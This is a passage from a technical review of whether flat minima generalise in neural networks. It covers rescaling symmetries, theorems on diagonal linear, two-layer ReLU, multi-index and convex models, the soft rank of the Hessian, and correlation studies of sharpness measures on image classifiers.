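One can reply that nobody multiplies a layer by a million after training. If training only reaches well-balanced solutions, ordinary sharpness might still be a fair way to compare them.

The two-weight network somewhat supports this reply. Under gradient descent with very small steps, a² and b² both change at the rate −2ab(ab − 1), so a² − b² keeps its starting value. Training from (0.5, 0.5) leads to (1, 1). To end at (10, 0.1), training must start with a² − b² = 99.99, a far greater imbalance than standard random starting weights normally produce.

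Gradient descent with learning rate η cannot settle at a minimum whose largest Hessian eigenvalue is more than 2/η, because it overshoots by more at each step. At η = 0.1 the limit is 20, which rules out (10, 0.1) but allows every solution from (1, 1) to about (4.47, 0.22). Sharpness varies tenfold across that range, although the function stays the same.

Miyagawa (2026), in *Symmetry-quotient Flatness and Generalization*, proves a related bound for stochastic gradient descent after removing the symmetries. If the expected squared distance from a solution does not grow from one step to the next, the trace of the Hessian in the reduced space is at most 2B/η, where B is the batch size. With B = 128 and η = 0.1, the bound is 2,560. The theorem supports the reply only indirectly, because it describes steps taken in the reduced space, whereas an ordinary gradient step depends on which of the equivalent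 networks it starts from.

Batch normalisation weakens the reply further. Rescaling the weights v before such a layer doesn't change the loss, so the gradient is perpendicular to v. Each step of plain gradient descent therefore lengthens v, while weight decay shortens it, and the final length depends on the learning rate and the strength of the decay. For the same function, the curvature of the loss with respect to v is inversely proportional to the square of v's length. Two normal training runs can therefore differ in sharpness partly because of their settings, even if they learn similar functions. This may be one reason why Mason-Williams and colleagues found that weight decay often led to sharper minima.

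Rescaling also complicates the evidence from methods that lower sharpness on purpose. In the limit that Wen and colleagues analyse, full-batch SAM drifts towards solutions where the Hessian's largest eigenvalue is smaller. On the two-weight network it would move from (3, 1/3) to (1, 1), which cuts that eigenvalue from 9.1 to 2 without changing any prediction. A fall in ordinary sharpness after training with SAM therefore does not by itself show that the network has learned a better function.

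Opazo rejects the reply, arguing that a measure meant to describe the function a network computes fails if it gives different values to any two equivalent networks, however rarely training produces such a pair. That is right for a robustness guarantee or a claim about what the network has learned, but a statistical predictor can tolerate differences in scale that are small compared with the differences it is meant to detect. Whether they are small depends on which networks one compares. Ordinary sharpness is most likely to mislead when the networks were trained with different learning rates or weight decay.

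## Theoretical results on when flat solutions generalise

Rescaling changes a network's sharpness without changing its function, but this does not settle whether the flattest network that fits the training data generalises. In a few simple models, researchers can work out which solutions are flattest and how well they perform on new data. Whether these solutions generalise depends on the data, the architecture and the definition of sharpness.

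### Diagonal linear networks

Andriushchenko and colleagues analyse a linear model that gives each of its d inputs two weights. Its output is Σ βᵢxᵢ with βᵢ = uᵢvᵢ, which is equivalent to d copies of the two-weight network side by side. If the loss is half the squared error and the inputs are whitened, meaning uncorrelated and equally scaled across the training set, the Hessian at a perfect fit splits into one 2 × 2 block per input, with rows (vᵢ², uᵢvᵢ) and (uᵢvᵢ, uᵢ²). Each block has eigenvalues 0 and uᵢ² + vᵢ², the second of which again changes under rescaling.

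To remove this dependence, let uᵢ move in proportion to √(|uᵢ|/|vᵢ|) and vᵢ in proportion to √(|vᵢ|/|uᵢ|). (Andriushchenko and colleagues print the two factors the other way round, but their result needs this order.) The block's diagonal entries both become |βᵢ|, and its eigenvalues become 0 and 2|βᵢ|. Hence

average-case sharpness ≈ ρ² Σ |βᵢ|,

worst-case sharpness ≈ ρ² max |βᵢ|.

No single definition of sharpness is right for both sparse and dense data. Suppose the coefficients (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4) both fit the training data. The first solution is flatter on average because its coefficients have a smaller sum (1 against 1.6), while the second is flatter in the worst case because its largest coefficient is smaller (0.4 against 1). A small sum is a good sign if the truth is sparse, with most inputs irrelevant, but a small maximum is a better one if every input contributes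 a little.

The scaling matters as much as the choice between average and maximum. Standard adaptive sharpness replaces |βᵢ| with βᵢ² in both formulas. The sums then become 1 and 0.64, which reverses the average-case ranking of the two solutions.

Andriushchenko and colleagues trained 200 such networks on a sparse problem with 200 inputs, using different learning rates and starting weights. The rescaled trace had a rank correlation of about 0.8 with test loss, higher than the ordinary trace had. The rescaled largest eigenvalue could rank the networks in the opposite order to the rescaled trace.

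The whitening assumption rules out comparing different perfect fits, because exactly whitened data needs at least as many examples as inputs, and then only one set of coefficients fits perfectly. The formula for the maximum needs the assumption, but the formula for the average holds without it, because the trace depends on the scale of each input and not on correlations between inputs.

### Two-layer networks with and without biases

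In *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization* (2023), Wen, Li and Ma, who also worked out which curvature SAM reduces, study ReLU networks with one hidden layer. Each input is a list of d numbers, all 1 or −1, and the label is the product of the first two, so the other d − 2 are irrelevant. Sharpness here is the trace of the Hessian, which SAM tends to lower when it uses one example per step.

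Whether all the flattest solutions generalise turns out to depend on biases, the constants that hidden units add to their weighted sums before the ReLU. With half the squared error as the loss, the trace at a perfect fit is the average of ‖∇f(xᵢ)‖² over the training examples, where f is the network's output. Consider a hidden unit with a bias. If its value on some input is h > 0 and its output weight is a, it contributes a²(d + 1) + h² to ‖∇f‖² there. This is never less than 2√(d + 1) · |ah|, and ah is what the unit adds to the output. The active units together must produce a label of 1 or −1, so

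trace ≥ 2√(d + 1).

A network reaches this minimum if h = |a|√(d + 1) for every active unit and no active unit raises the output while another lowers it. Two very different networks meet both conditions.

The first network has four hidden units, one for each combination of values of the two relevant inputs. For example, ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) is 1 if both inputs are 1, and 0 otherwise. With output weights of 1 or −1, and a suitable rescaling between the layers, this network is right on every possible input.

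The second network has one hidden unit per training example. The unit for example xᵢ is ReLU(xᵢ · x − d + 1), which is 1 when x = xᵢ and 0 for every other list of ones and minus ones. The network memorises the training labels and outputs 0 for every other input. With d = 30 and 100 training examples, it is right on 100 of about a billion possible inputs. Its trace is 11.1, the same as the four-unit network's.

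Without biases, a hidden unit cannot single out one input so easily. If its weighted sum is negative for x, it is positive for −x, so the unit is active on about half of all inputs unless the sum is often exactly zero. Wen and colleagues prove that if n is at least of order d log d, every flattest solution without biases has a population loss of at most order d/n, up to logarithmic factors. They show that minimal sharpness limits the sum, over hidden units, of the length of the incoming weight vector times the size of the outgoing weight. In the example with biases, this sum (excluding the biases) is 5.7 for the four-unit network and 548 for the memorising one, so minimal sharpness no longer limits it.

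Wen and colleagues also study two simplified normalisation layers. Their batch normalisation divides each hidden unit's value by its typical size over the training set, and their layer normalisation divides all the hidden values for one input by their combined length. They ran SAM on all four architectures with d = 30 and n = 100.

| Two-layer ReLU network | Do all the flattest solutions generalise? | Did SAM generalise? |
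|---|---|---|
| Without biases | yes | yes |
| With biases | no | no |
| Simplified batch normalisation | yes, under a strict condition on the training set | yes |
| Simplified layer normalisation | no | yes |

When the network had biases, SAM reached a much flatter solution than gradient descent with weight decay, but its test performance was much worse and started to deteriorate after 4,000 passes through the data. Replacing ReLU with a smooth version gave a similar result.

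The last row is harder to explain. With layer normalisation, SAM found a solution that generalises almost perfectly, but low sharpness cannot be the reason, because memorising solutions of minimal sharpness exist there too. SAM might have lowered the trace merely by enlarging the first layer, but it still generalised when Wen and colleagues fixed that layer's norm at 10. They do not know why SAM finds a solution that generalises.

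With batch normalisation, the proof requires every pattern of irrelevant inputs in the training set to appear with all four combinations of the two relevant inputs. Real data would hardly ever meet this condition, but SAM generalised without it. In the trained network, the first-layer weights on the relevant inputs had norms of about 42.5, while the largest norm for any other input was 5.65.

These results all concern one artificial task, and the positive theorems cover only solutions at or very near the minimum trace. They do not show that a network with a somewhat lower trace than another will generalise better.

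### Multi-index models

*Flatness and Generalization* (2026) covers a broader class of regression problems, multi-index models with Gaussian inputs. In these models, the label depends on the inputs only through a few unknown directions, plus noise. The network again has one hidden layer and no biases. Its activation function, such as ReLU or squaring, is homogeneous, which means that multiplying its input by α > 0 multiplies its output by a fixed power of α.

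The first step is to remove the effect of rescaling by finding the flattest version of each network. Give a ReLU unit incoming weights of length 1 and an outgoing weight a. Multiplying the incoming weights by α and dividing a by α turns the unit's contribution to the trace into about α²/2 + a²d/(2α²), which is smallest at α² = |a|√d. The minimum is |a|√d, so for the whole network

lowest trace under rescaling ≈ √d · Σ |aⱼ|.

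As in the diagonal networks, average-case sharpness becomes a sum of absolute coefficients.

The paper then shows that a network generalises badly if its incoming weights are nearly perpendicular to the directions that matter. With ReLU, the trace of such a network is at least about √n times the minimum, even after the best rescaling. By contrast, solutions with a trace of the same order as the minimum have an excess population loss that shrinks as a power of n, provided that there is little noise and that a small network of the same type can closely approximate the true function.

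The noise condition is strict. Up to constants, the noise must have a standard deviation below 1/√(mn), where m is the number of hidden units. The paper's experiments use n = 500 and m = 5,000, so the limit is about 0.0006 for labels that vary by about 1.

A more serious limitation is that each theorem holds with high probability for a single network, not for all flattest networks at once. Training chooses the weights after seeing the data, so the guarantee does not cover a trained network. This gap allows a counterexample when n = d, a setting the paper analyses. The Gaussian inputs are then linearly independent, so for each training example some weight vector gives 1 on that example and −1 on all the others. A network with one ReLU unit per example can therefore memorise the labels without biases. By the same inequality as before, no perfect fit has a lower trace, but this network predicts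 poorly on new inputs. The paper attributes the counterexample of Wen and colleagues to its discrete inputs, but this version works with Gaussian ones.

The experiments draw random incoming weights with a chosen degree of alignment to the true directions, then solve for the outgoing weights that minimise the trace, so they do not train networks either. The flattest solutions generalised with every activation function tested when the label depended on five directions. When it depended on only one, they generalised with squaring and leaky ReLU but not with ReLU. They also failed to generalise on a target function that no two-layer network of this kind can approximate well.

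### Convex losses

*Flat Minima and Generalization* (Schliserman, Vansover-Hager and Koren, 2025) shows that flat solutions can fail to generalise even when the loss is convex and its minima therefore form one connected region. The paper uses an unusually strict definition of flatness, under which a minimum is flat if the training loss is exactly zero everywhere within a distance R of it.

In their construction, every training example is a list of 2ⁿ random bits zᵢ, each 0 or 1 with equal probability. The model has one weight per bit and one extra weight v, and its weight vector has length at most 1. The loss on an example is

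½ [ √(Σ zᵢwᵢ² + v²) − R ]²

if the bracket is positive, and zero otherwise. Any one bit is 0 in all n examples with probability 2⁻ⁿ. As there are 2ⁿ bits, the chance that this happens to at least one of them is about 63%. Now set the weight on such a bit to 1 and all the others to 0. The training loss is zero, and it stays zero after any move of length up to R, because the training examples never involve that bit. On new examples the bit is 1 half the time, so the population loss is (1 − R)²/4, which is 1/16 for R = ½.

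A sharp solution, with v = R and all other weights at zero, does better. Its loss is zero on every possible example, but the training loss rises as soon as v grows. The solution with all weights at zero is flat and also has zero loss on every example, so this construction does not show that every flat solution fails. Schliserman and colleagues leave open whether there is a case where every flat solution does fail.

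They then show that methods that look for flat solutions can still find ones that generalise badly. They construct a problem in which gradient descent on the robust loss reaches a flat minimum, but the population loss after T steps with learning rate η is at least of order η²(ρ − R)²T, which can be as large as a constant. SAM can do equally badly when R = 0, and in another example it converges to a sharp minimum although a flat one exists. Ordinary gradient descent and stochastic gradient descent reach a population loss of order 1/n in the same setting.

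These are worst cases with artificial loss functions. When several nearby points tie for the highest loss, the proof for robust-loss descent relies on choosing which one the method uses. The bounds also need a search radius larger than the flat region. Above all, the number of weights grows exponentially with the number of examples, n. The first construction needs about a million weights for 20 examples and would need 2 to the power of 50,000 for 50,000 examples. The robust-loss theorem is vacuous for such models, so the construction does not contradict it. The construction does rule out a generalisation guarantee based on flatness that ignores the number of weights, even for convex losses.

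### The soft rank of the Hessian

The largest eigenvalue and the trace both grow in proportion to the curvature. Shoham, Mor-Yosef and Avron (2025), in *Flatness After All?*, argue for a measure that levels off. If λᵢ are the eigenvalues of the Hessian and γ is the strength of weight decay, then

soft rank = Σ λᵢ / (λᵢ + γ).

A direction adds almost 1 to the soft rank if its curvature is much larger than γ, and almost 0 if its curvature is much smaller. The soft rank is therefore roughly the number of directions that the data determine more strongly than weight decay does.

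The earlier example of a line fitted to noisy points, where the expected excess loss did not depend on the curvature, shows why this could be the right quantity. If the loss is the negative log-likelihood, the expected generalisation gap in that example is 1/n for the single weight, whether the curvature is 1 or 100.

A classical formula extends this to models with many weights. As n grows, n times the expected gap approaches the trace of CH⁻¹, where C is the covariance of the gradients on individual examples and H includes weight decay. Shoham and colleagues prove that C equals the Hessian without weight decay under two assumptions. The first is that the network is calibrated, so that of the inputs to which it assigns a probability of 80%, 80% do belong to the predicted class. The second is that its errors and its confidence are uncorrelated with the derivatives of its outputs. The trace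 of CH⁻¹ then becomes the soft rank, and

expected generalisation gap ≈ soft rank / n,

with an error that vanishes as γ approaches zero.

Soft rank can rank networks quite differently from the older measures. In the earlier example, with γ = 0.001, the network with a single eigenvalue of 100 has a soft rank of about 1 and a trace of 100. The network with a million eigenvalues of 0.001 has a soft rank of about 500,000 and a trace of 1,000. By soft rank, the first network is far better, even though its top eigenvalue is much larger.

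Rescaling has little effect on the soft rank when γ is small. In the two-weight network with half the squared error and γ = 0.01, the soft rank is 0.995 at (1, 1) and 0.9999 at (10, 0.1). As γ → 0, the soft rank approaches the ordinary rank of the Hessian, which rescaling does not change.

Shoham and colleagues trained three small architectures on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers), varying the training-set size, learning rate, batch size and strength of weight decay. They approximated the Hessian by a related matrix that is easier to compute from the training data.

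| Measure | Rank correlation with the generalisation gap |
|---|---|
| Soft rank | 0.84 |
| Trace | 0.28 |
| Largest eigenvalue | 0.08 |

The difference is striking, but the comparison is not quite even. The soft rank's formula includes the strength of weight decay, which varied between the networks and affects generalisation directly. Some of the soft rank's advantage over the trace may come from this extra information.

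The theory's assumptions also fit worst in the cases where people most want a prediction. The theory lets n grow while the network stays fixed, but modern image classifiers have many more weights than examples. It also assumes calibration, which networks that fit their training data perfectly often violate by being overconfident. For such networks, Shoham and colleagues multiply the soft rank by a second factor, the ratio of the network's squared error to its own estimate of its uncertainty. They prove that this ratio approaches zero on the training set as a network overfits. On test data, confident mistakes make the ratio large, so only the soft rank can be estimated from the training set.

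### From weight changes to input changes

None of these results explains why a network whose output is insensitive to small weight changes should do better on new inputs. Ma and Ying (2021) propose a mechanism in *On Linear Stability of SGD and Input-Smoothness of Neural Networks*. The first layer multiplies the input x by a weight matrix W₁, and the rest of the network depends on x only through W₁x. Changing the input by a small δ changes this product by W₁δ, and so does adding W₁δxᵀ/‖x‖² to W₁. If the output barely responds to small weight changes, it must therefore also barely respond to small input changes.

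For a network with a single output, let J be the vector of derivatives of the output with respect to W₁x. The gradient with respect to W₁ has length ‖J‖‖x‖, and the gradient with respect to the input is W₁ᵀJ. Therefore

‖gradient in x‖ ≤ (‖W₁‖ / ‖x‖) · ‖gradient in W₁‖,

where ‖W₁‖ is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. At a perfect fit, the average squared gradient over all the weights is again the trace of the Hessian. So

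average squared input gradient ≤ (‖W₁‖² / smallest ‖xᵢ‖²) · trace of H.

At every solution of the two-weight network with input 1, the output changes with the input at rate w₁w₂ = 1. The bound gives 2 at (1, 1) but about 10,000 at (10, 0.1). It is loose because its last step replaces the first layer's gradient with the gradient for all the weights. Ma and Ying reply that training keeps the layers fairly balanced. In a network they trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, the average norm of the first layer rose from 1.03 to 2.27 and then levelled off.

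Low sharpness limits a network's sensitivity to its input only when the first-layer weights are also small. The memorising network from the product task has a large first layer, and with d = 30 its output changes at a rate of 5.5 per unit of input at the training examples, compared with 1.4 for the four-unit network, although the two have equal traces.

To get from here to generalisation, Ma and Ying assume that most test inputs lie within a distance δ of some training input. If the network and the true function both change slowly, the network's error at the test input is small. Their bound has the form

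population loss ≲ n^(1/q) δ² + εM²,

where ε is the share of test inputs with no training input that close, M limits the size of the outputs, and q is the order of a stability condition on stochastic gradient descent. The network must fit the training data perfectly, and its weight gradients must not grow too much nearby.

The closeness assumption is the hardest to satisfy. If the data fill D dimensions, halving the distance to the nearest training example takes about 2ᴰ times as many examples, or about a million times as many when D = 20. Ma and Ying therefore expect the bound to work well only for data near low-dimensional surfaces. The stability condition is also weak in its simplest form (q = 1). It limits the average squared derivative for each weight to 2/η, so with η = 0.1 and a million weights the trace could be 20 million.

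Petzka and colleagues apply a similar idea at a later layer, through relative flatness. They split the generalisation gap into two parts, as explained in *FAM* (2023), a paper on a training method based on that measure. The first part depends on how well the network tolerates changes in its features, and the second on how well the training set represents the data source. Flatness is relevant only to the first. *Flatness and Generalization* objects that their theorem requires labels to be constant around each example and is vacuous when n is about equal to the number of inputs.

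Chen and colleagues point out that the original inequality does not explain the strong correlation Ma and Ying observed between weight gradients and input gradients across trained networks, because the factor in front of the trace also varies from network to network. They make the bound more stable by replacing the smallest input length with a kind of average and including the sensitivity to every layer's input. They also prove versions with sharpness measures that rescaling does not change.

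Like the results on diagonal, two-layer and multi-index models, these proofs use squared error, whereas most classifiers train with cross-entropy. Under cross-entropy, large weights can make a low-loss classifier look flat. In *Flatness is a False Friend*, Granziol (2020) therefore expects penalties on large weights to produce sharper solutions that generalise better, and observed this in models from logistic regression to wide residual networks. Chen and colleagues avoid this problem by computing sharpness as if the loss were squared error. Across 181 pretrained vision transformers, their sharpness-based bounds correlated positively with sensitivity to the input.

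They conclude that sharpness measures how strongly a network compresses small differences between inputs, not how well it generalises. Whether such compression helps depends on the task. In the product task with 30 inputs, flipping either of the first two reverses the label, and the other 28 have no effect. A good network has to respond to the first two and ignore the rest, but limiting its total sensitivity does not determine which inputs it ignores.

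## Correlation studies on convolutional image classifiers

Few of the theorems about flat solutions apply to the image classifiers that people train in practice. The evidence for these classifiers comes from studies that rank many trained networks by sharpness and by generalisation gap. Most of these studies use convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across a whole image and take little enough compute that researchers can train thousands of them. The reported correlations range from strongly positive to slightly negative, depending heavily on which training settings the researchers vary and how far they move the weights when they measure sharpness.

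### Kendall's τ and its granulated form

To compute Kendall's τ, take every pair of networks and check whether the sharper of the two also has the larger gap. Then

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs.

The score is 1 if sharpness and the gap rank the networks identically, −1 if one ranking reverses the other, and close to 0 if the two are unrelated. Suppose three networks have gaps of 10, 12 and 15 percentage points and sharpness values of 1, 3 and 2. Sharpness and the gap order two of the three pairs the same way, so τ = (2 − 1)/3 = 1/3. Without ties, the share of pairs that sharpness orders correctly is (1 + τ)/2, so a τ of 0.4 means it orders 70% of pairs correctly.

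Because τ depends only on ranks, it can test a measure taken from a vacuous bound, whose numerical value is useless. But τ is noisy in small studies. If 30 networks have sharpness values unrelated to their generalisation gaps, τ still has a standard deviation of about 0.13.

Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, warn that a measure can have a high τ merely because it tracks network depth. Deeper networks generalised better in their experiments, so a measure that ranked networks by depth alone, and ordered those of equal depth at random, would have scored 0.36.

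They therefore add a granulated version that varies one setting at a time. To score a measure on the learning rate, for example, they group networks that differ only in learning rate, compute τ within each group, and average over the groups to get ψ. The overall score, Ψ, is the average of ψ over all the settings. The depth-only measure gets a Ψ of only 0.11, because its ranking is random in every group where depth is constant.

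### From one setting to seven

Modern interest in sharpness began in 2016, when Keskar and colleagues trained six networks with small and with large batches, changing no other setting. The large-batch solutions generalised worse and were sharper by one to two orders of magnitude. In 2017, Neyshabur and colleagues added networks of different widths and networks trained on random labels, but they judged the relationship between sharpness and generalisation from plots of a few networks.

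Jiang and colleagues ran a far larger study, testing over 40 measures. They trained small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, varying the batch size, dropout (switching off random units during training), learning rate, depth, width, weight decay and optimiser. Three values for each of these seven settings gave 3⁷ = 2,187 networks. Five repetitions and further runs on SVHN brought the total to more than 10,000.

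Jiang and colleagues trained every network until its cross-entropy reached about 0.01. With a fixed number of steps, some networks would have fitted the training data more closely than others, and the training loss alone would have predicted the generalisation gap. This stopping rule meant they had to leave out data augmentation, because many networks cannot reach such a low loss with it. Their results therefore do not cover one of the methods that, according to Mason-Williams and colleagues, often make minima sharper and test results better.

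Their sharpness measures are based on the largest perturbation that keeps the training error at or below 10%, whereas the usual definition fixes a radius and measures how much the loss rises. A network that tolerates only a small perturbation counts as sharp. The perturbation is either worst-case or random noise. Two of the measures divide the weight norm by the size of the tolerated perturbation, and the other two limit the change to each weight relative to its own size.

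| Setting varied | Worst case, with norm | Random noise, with norm | Worst case, relative | Random noise, relative | The setting itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch size | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Dropout | −0.36 | −0.08 | 0.15 | −0.22 | 0.97 |
| Learning rate | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.51 | 0.73 |
| Depth | 0.82 | 0.55 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Optimiser | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.19 | −0.06 |
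| Weight decay | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.74 | 0.15 | 0.74 |
| Width | 0.19 | −0.09 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| Average (Ψ) | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.32 | – |
| All pairs (τ) | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.48 | 0.37 | – |

The ranking in the last column is based on common beliefs about the training settings rather than on measurements of the trained network. One such belief is that a higher learning rate gives a smaller generalisation gap.

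The relative worst-case measure had the highest Ψ in the main results, and its correlation with generalisation was positive for all seven settings. The weight norm had a Ψ of 0.05 and the number of weights −0.15. A measure built from the product of the layers' largest stretching factors, which appears in well-known generalisation bounds, scored −0.43. Worst-case sharpness also predicted generalisation better than sharpness measured with random noise, even though the worst-case bound is necessarily looser.

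For comparison, Jiang and colleagues also ranked the networks by their true generalisation gaps after adding random errors with a standard deviation of two percentage points. This ranking had a Ψ of 0.49, slightly below that of the best sharpness measure, but its τ over all pairs was 0.71, compared with 0.48 for the sharpness measure. This is probably because changing one setting often alters the gap by less than the added error, while networks that differ in several settings are easier to tell apart. Sharpness therefore predicts small differences in the gap about as well as the noisy ranking does, but predicts large ones less well.

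### Failures hidden by an average

A measure can have a ψ of 0.5 because it is somewhat unreliable everywhere, or because it orders three quarters of the groups perfectly and the remaining quarter exactly backwards. Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020), in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, argue that a theory of generalisation should hold across the whole range it claims to cover, so they judge each measure by its worst result.

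They compared two combinations of settings at a time, differing only in learning rate, width, depth, training-set size or dataset. Each combination had ten networks with different random seeds, so each comparison had 100 pairings. For each comparison they computed how often a measure ranked the two networks in the wrong order, giving more weight to pairings with a larger difference in the generalisation gap. They discarded comparisons in which too many of these differences were small enough to be noise.

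Across 1.6 million evaluations of 24 measures, every measure had at least one comparison in which it was wrong for all the random seeds. This standard is severe, because a measure fails it with one bad comparison among thousands. But variation between random seeds is unlikely to explain a failure in every pairing that survives the noise filter.

The flatness measures in the study come from PAC-Bayes bounds and use random noise. One of them, which scales the noise to the size of the weights, predicted generalisation well when depth changed from three to four but failed completely when it changed from four to five. Almost all of its failures with depth came from CIFAR-10, where the smaller networks overfitted badly. The effect of width was hard to predict with any measure, partly because it was so small. Only 328 of 4,000 comparisons between widths showed a difference larger than the measurement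 noise.

No measure was much better than a coin flip on average for changes in depth on CIFAR-10. In the earlier study, all four sharpness measures had a ψ of at least 0.55 for depth on the same dataset. Dziugaite and colleagues point out that most of the earlier networks used dropout while theirs did not, that the two studies covered different ranges of settings, and that the earlier one did not filter out noise. A correlation between sharpness and the gap therefore depends on both the measure and the collection of networks, and it may not hold for another collection.

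### Adaptive sharpness and m-sharpness

In 2021, Kwon and colleagues compared adaptive sharpness with ordinary sharpness on wide residual networks trained on CIFAR-10. They varied four settings and used the same granulated score. With a Euclidean limit on the perturbation, the results were:

| Setting varied | Ordinary sharpness | Adaptive sharpness |
|---|---|---|
| Batch size | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| Learning rate | 0.56 | 0.58 |
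| Weight decay | −0.30 | 0.53 |
| Dropout | 0.10 | −0.09 |
| Average (Ψ) | 0.26 | 0.43 |
| All pairs (τ) | 0.17 | 0.64 |

Nearly all of the improvement in Ψ came from weight decay. This fits the rescaling argument, because shrinking the weights before a normalisation layer raises ordinary sharpness but leaves adaptive sharpness unchanged. For batch size and learning rate, where ordinary sharpness already correlated with generalisation in the expected direction, using adaptive sharpness made almost no difference.

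The large rise in τ has a similar explanation. When networks with different weight decay are ranked together, differences in weight scale distort almost every pairwise comparison, not just those between networks that differ only in weight decay.

Foret and colleagues found that m-sharpness predicts the generalisation gap better when it is computed over smaller groups of examples. They tested this on two collections of networks from a 2020 competition on predicting generalisation. They scored m-sharpness by its mutual information with the gap, which is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other.

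A possible explanation comes from Jiang and colleagues, who found that the variance of the gradients across batches at the end of training was positively correlated with the generalisation gap for all seven settings, with a Ψ of 0.29. When the groups are small, m-sharpness reflects such differences between gradients, but near a minimum they cancel out in sharpness computed over the whole set.

### The learning rate as a confounder

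Sharpness and generalisation can be correlated because the training recipe affects both. The learning rate η is the clearest case. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen et al., 2021) found that during full-batch training, the Hessian's largest eigenvalue usually rises to about 2/η, the stability limit, and then hovers there.

With η = 0.01 the largest eigenvalue should therefore approach 200, and with η = 0.1 it should approach 20. One can predict these values from the learning rate alone. If higher learning rates also improve generalisation for some unrelated reason, flatter networks will generalise better even if flatness contributes nothing. In ordinary practice the learning rate predicts the eigenvalue less closely, because small batches tend to keep the eigenvalue below 2/η, and under cross-entropy the eigenvalue usually falls again late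 in training.

The granulated score does not solve this problem. It prevents a measure from scoring well on one setting by tracking another, but a measure that merely tracks the learning rate would still score well on networks that differ only in learning rate. In the study by Jiang and colleagues, the learning rate itself had a ψ of 0.73 on such networks, and the best sharpness measure had 0.76. For weight decay, both scores were 0.74. Dropout is the exception. It has a large and consistent effect on the gap (0.97), but the best sharpness measure scores only 0.15 and the other three have negative scores.

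Sharpness has the advantage of being a single quantity that can rank models without information about their training settings, whereas ranking by the settings themselves requires a separate rule for each one. If sharpness only reflected the learning rate, it would not also correctly rank models that differ in depth or weight decay.

Jiang and colleagues tried to get closer to causes with a second test. They fixed up to two settings and measured how much knowing which of two networks is sharper reduces the remaining uncertainty about which has the larger generalisation gap. A measure's score is its lowest result over all choices of the fixed settings. The relative worst-case measure scored highest, at 0.054, and the other three sharpness measures scored between 0.022 and 0.024. For comparison, ranking networks by their true gap with random errors of five percentage points scored 0.050. The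 best sharpness measure therefore gives some information about the gap that no two settings account for, but it removes only about 5% of the uncertainty, and the five settings left free can still confound the result.

Dziugaite and colleagues use a simpler model, the support vector machine, to show how a quantity can predict generalisation without causing it. A support vector machine separates two classes with the plane that leaves the widest margin between them. Under its usual training rule, a wide margin goes with a small weight norm, so the norm can predict the test error. But multiplying all the weights by ten after training makes the norm ten times larger and leaves every prediction unchanged. The norm is a by-product of the data and the training rule, and it is informative only if nobody alters it directly. Sharpness may also be a by-product of training that predicts generalisation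 without causing it.

Changing the training settings to alter sharpness directly tests whether generalisation changes with it. In *On the Maximum Hessian Eigenvalue and Generalization*, Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2023) found that raising the batch size and learning rate together could change the largest Hessian eigenvalue without affecting generalisation. At least for this measure of sharpness, the correlation with generalisation can therefore disappear under standard training.

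### Networks with the same test error

If a measure depends mostly on the training settings, it should vary a lot between networks that generalise equally well. *Position* tests this for many measures on FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10, using three architectures, seven learning rates from 0.001 to 0.1, two optimisers, two stopping rules and eight random seeds. Within each combination of dataset and architecture, the paper pairs networks whose test errors differ by at most one percentage point and computes the typical ratio between their values of each measure.

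| Measure | Typical ratio at equal test error |
|---|---|
| Number of weights | 1.0 |
| Flatness under noise scaled to each weight | 1.3 |
| Flatness under equal noise on every weight | 1.5 |
| PAC-Bayes measure combining noise and weight norm | 1.7 |
| Weight norm | 2.4 |
| Path norm | 2.9 |
| Distance from the starting weights | 4.1 |

The path norm adds up the squared products of the weights along every path through the network. Both flatness measures are much more stable than the measures based on norms alone. However, a measure can be stable without being useful, as the number of weights is. The ratios would also be more informative if compared with the ratios for networks with different test errors. A typical 1.5-fold difference is harmless if a network that generalises clearly worse is ten times as sharp, but it makes the ranking unreliable if that network is only 1.2 times as sharp.

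The effect of the training recipe is easier to see when the data also change. *Position* tracked the combined PAC-Bayes measure while replacing a growing share of the training labels with wrong ones. With the Adam optimiser and a learning rate of 0.01, the measure rose from about 3.6 to 4.7, as it should. With a learning rate of 0.001, it stayed around 8, tracing a shallow U. With stochastic gradient descent at the original learning rate, it stayed between 12 and 13. Changing the optimiser therefore changed the measure by a factor of about three, while corrupting the labels changed it by at most a third.

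The measure also gave nearly the same values for MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10, although the networks' test errors on these datasets differ greatly. Under Adam, the measure kept growing after the network had reached 100% training accuracy, by which time the test error had settled.

These results concern noise-based measures, so they do not directly show how worst-case sharpness behaves. *Position* recommends measuring the function a network computes rather than its weights. Its example is a PAC-Bayes bound based on the probability that an architecture with random weights fits the training data. That bound puts the three datasets in the right order, but it is the same for every network with a given architecture and training set, so it cannot rank networks that differ only in training recipe.

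### Larger perturbations

Cheng and colleagues (2026) suggest that the size of the perturbation matters more than the choice between a worst case and an average. For each architecture, they varied the learning rate, batch size, weight decay and momentum, and kept the 24 to 58 networks whose training loss was at most 0.01. They compared sharpness and complexity jointly and also tested each measure alone. The table gives the share of all pairs of networks trained with stochastic gradient descent that each measure alone ordered wrongly.

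| Networks | Hessian trace | Average rise under large noise | Weight norm | Output norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 55.4% | 13.3% | 14.0% | 25.7% |
| VGG-13, CIFAR-10 | 63.3% | 21.2% | 18.2% | 24.1% |
| ResNet-18 without batch normalisation, CIFAR-10 | 63.4% | 19.1% | 36.4% | 16.2% |
| VGG-13 without batch normalisation, CIFAR-10 | 56.8% | 17.5% | 46.7% | 13.1% |
| Wide residual network, CIFAR-100 | 46.0% | 5.8% | 11.2% | 10.9% |
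| Wide residual network without batch normalisation, CIFAR-100 | 58.1% | 46.3% | 41.9% | 29.1% |

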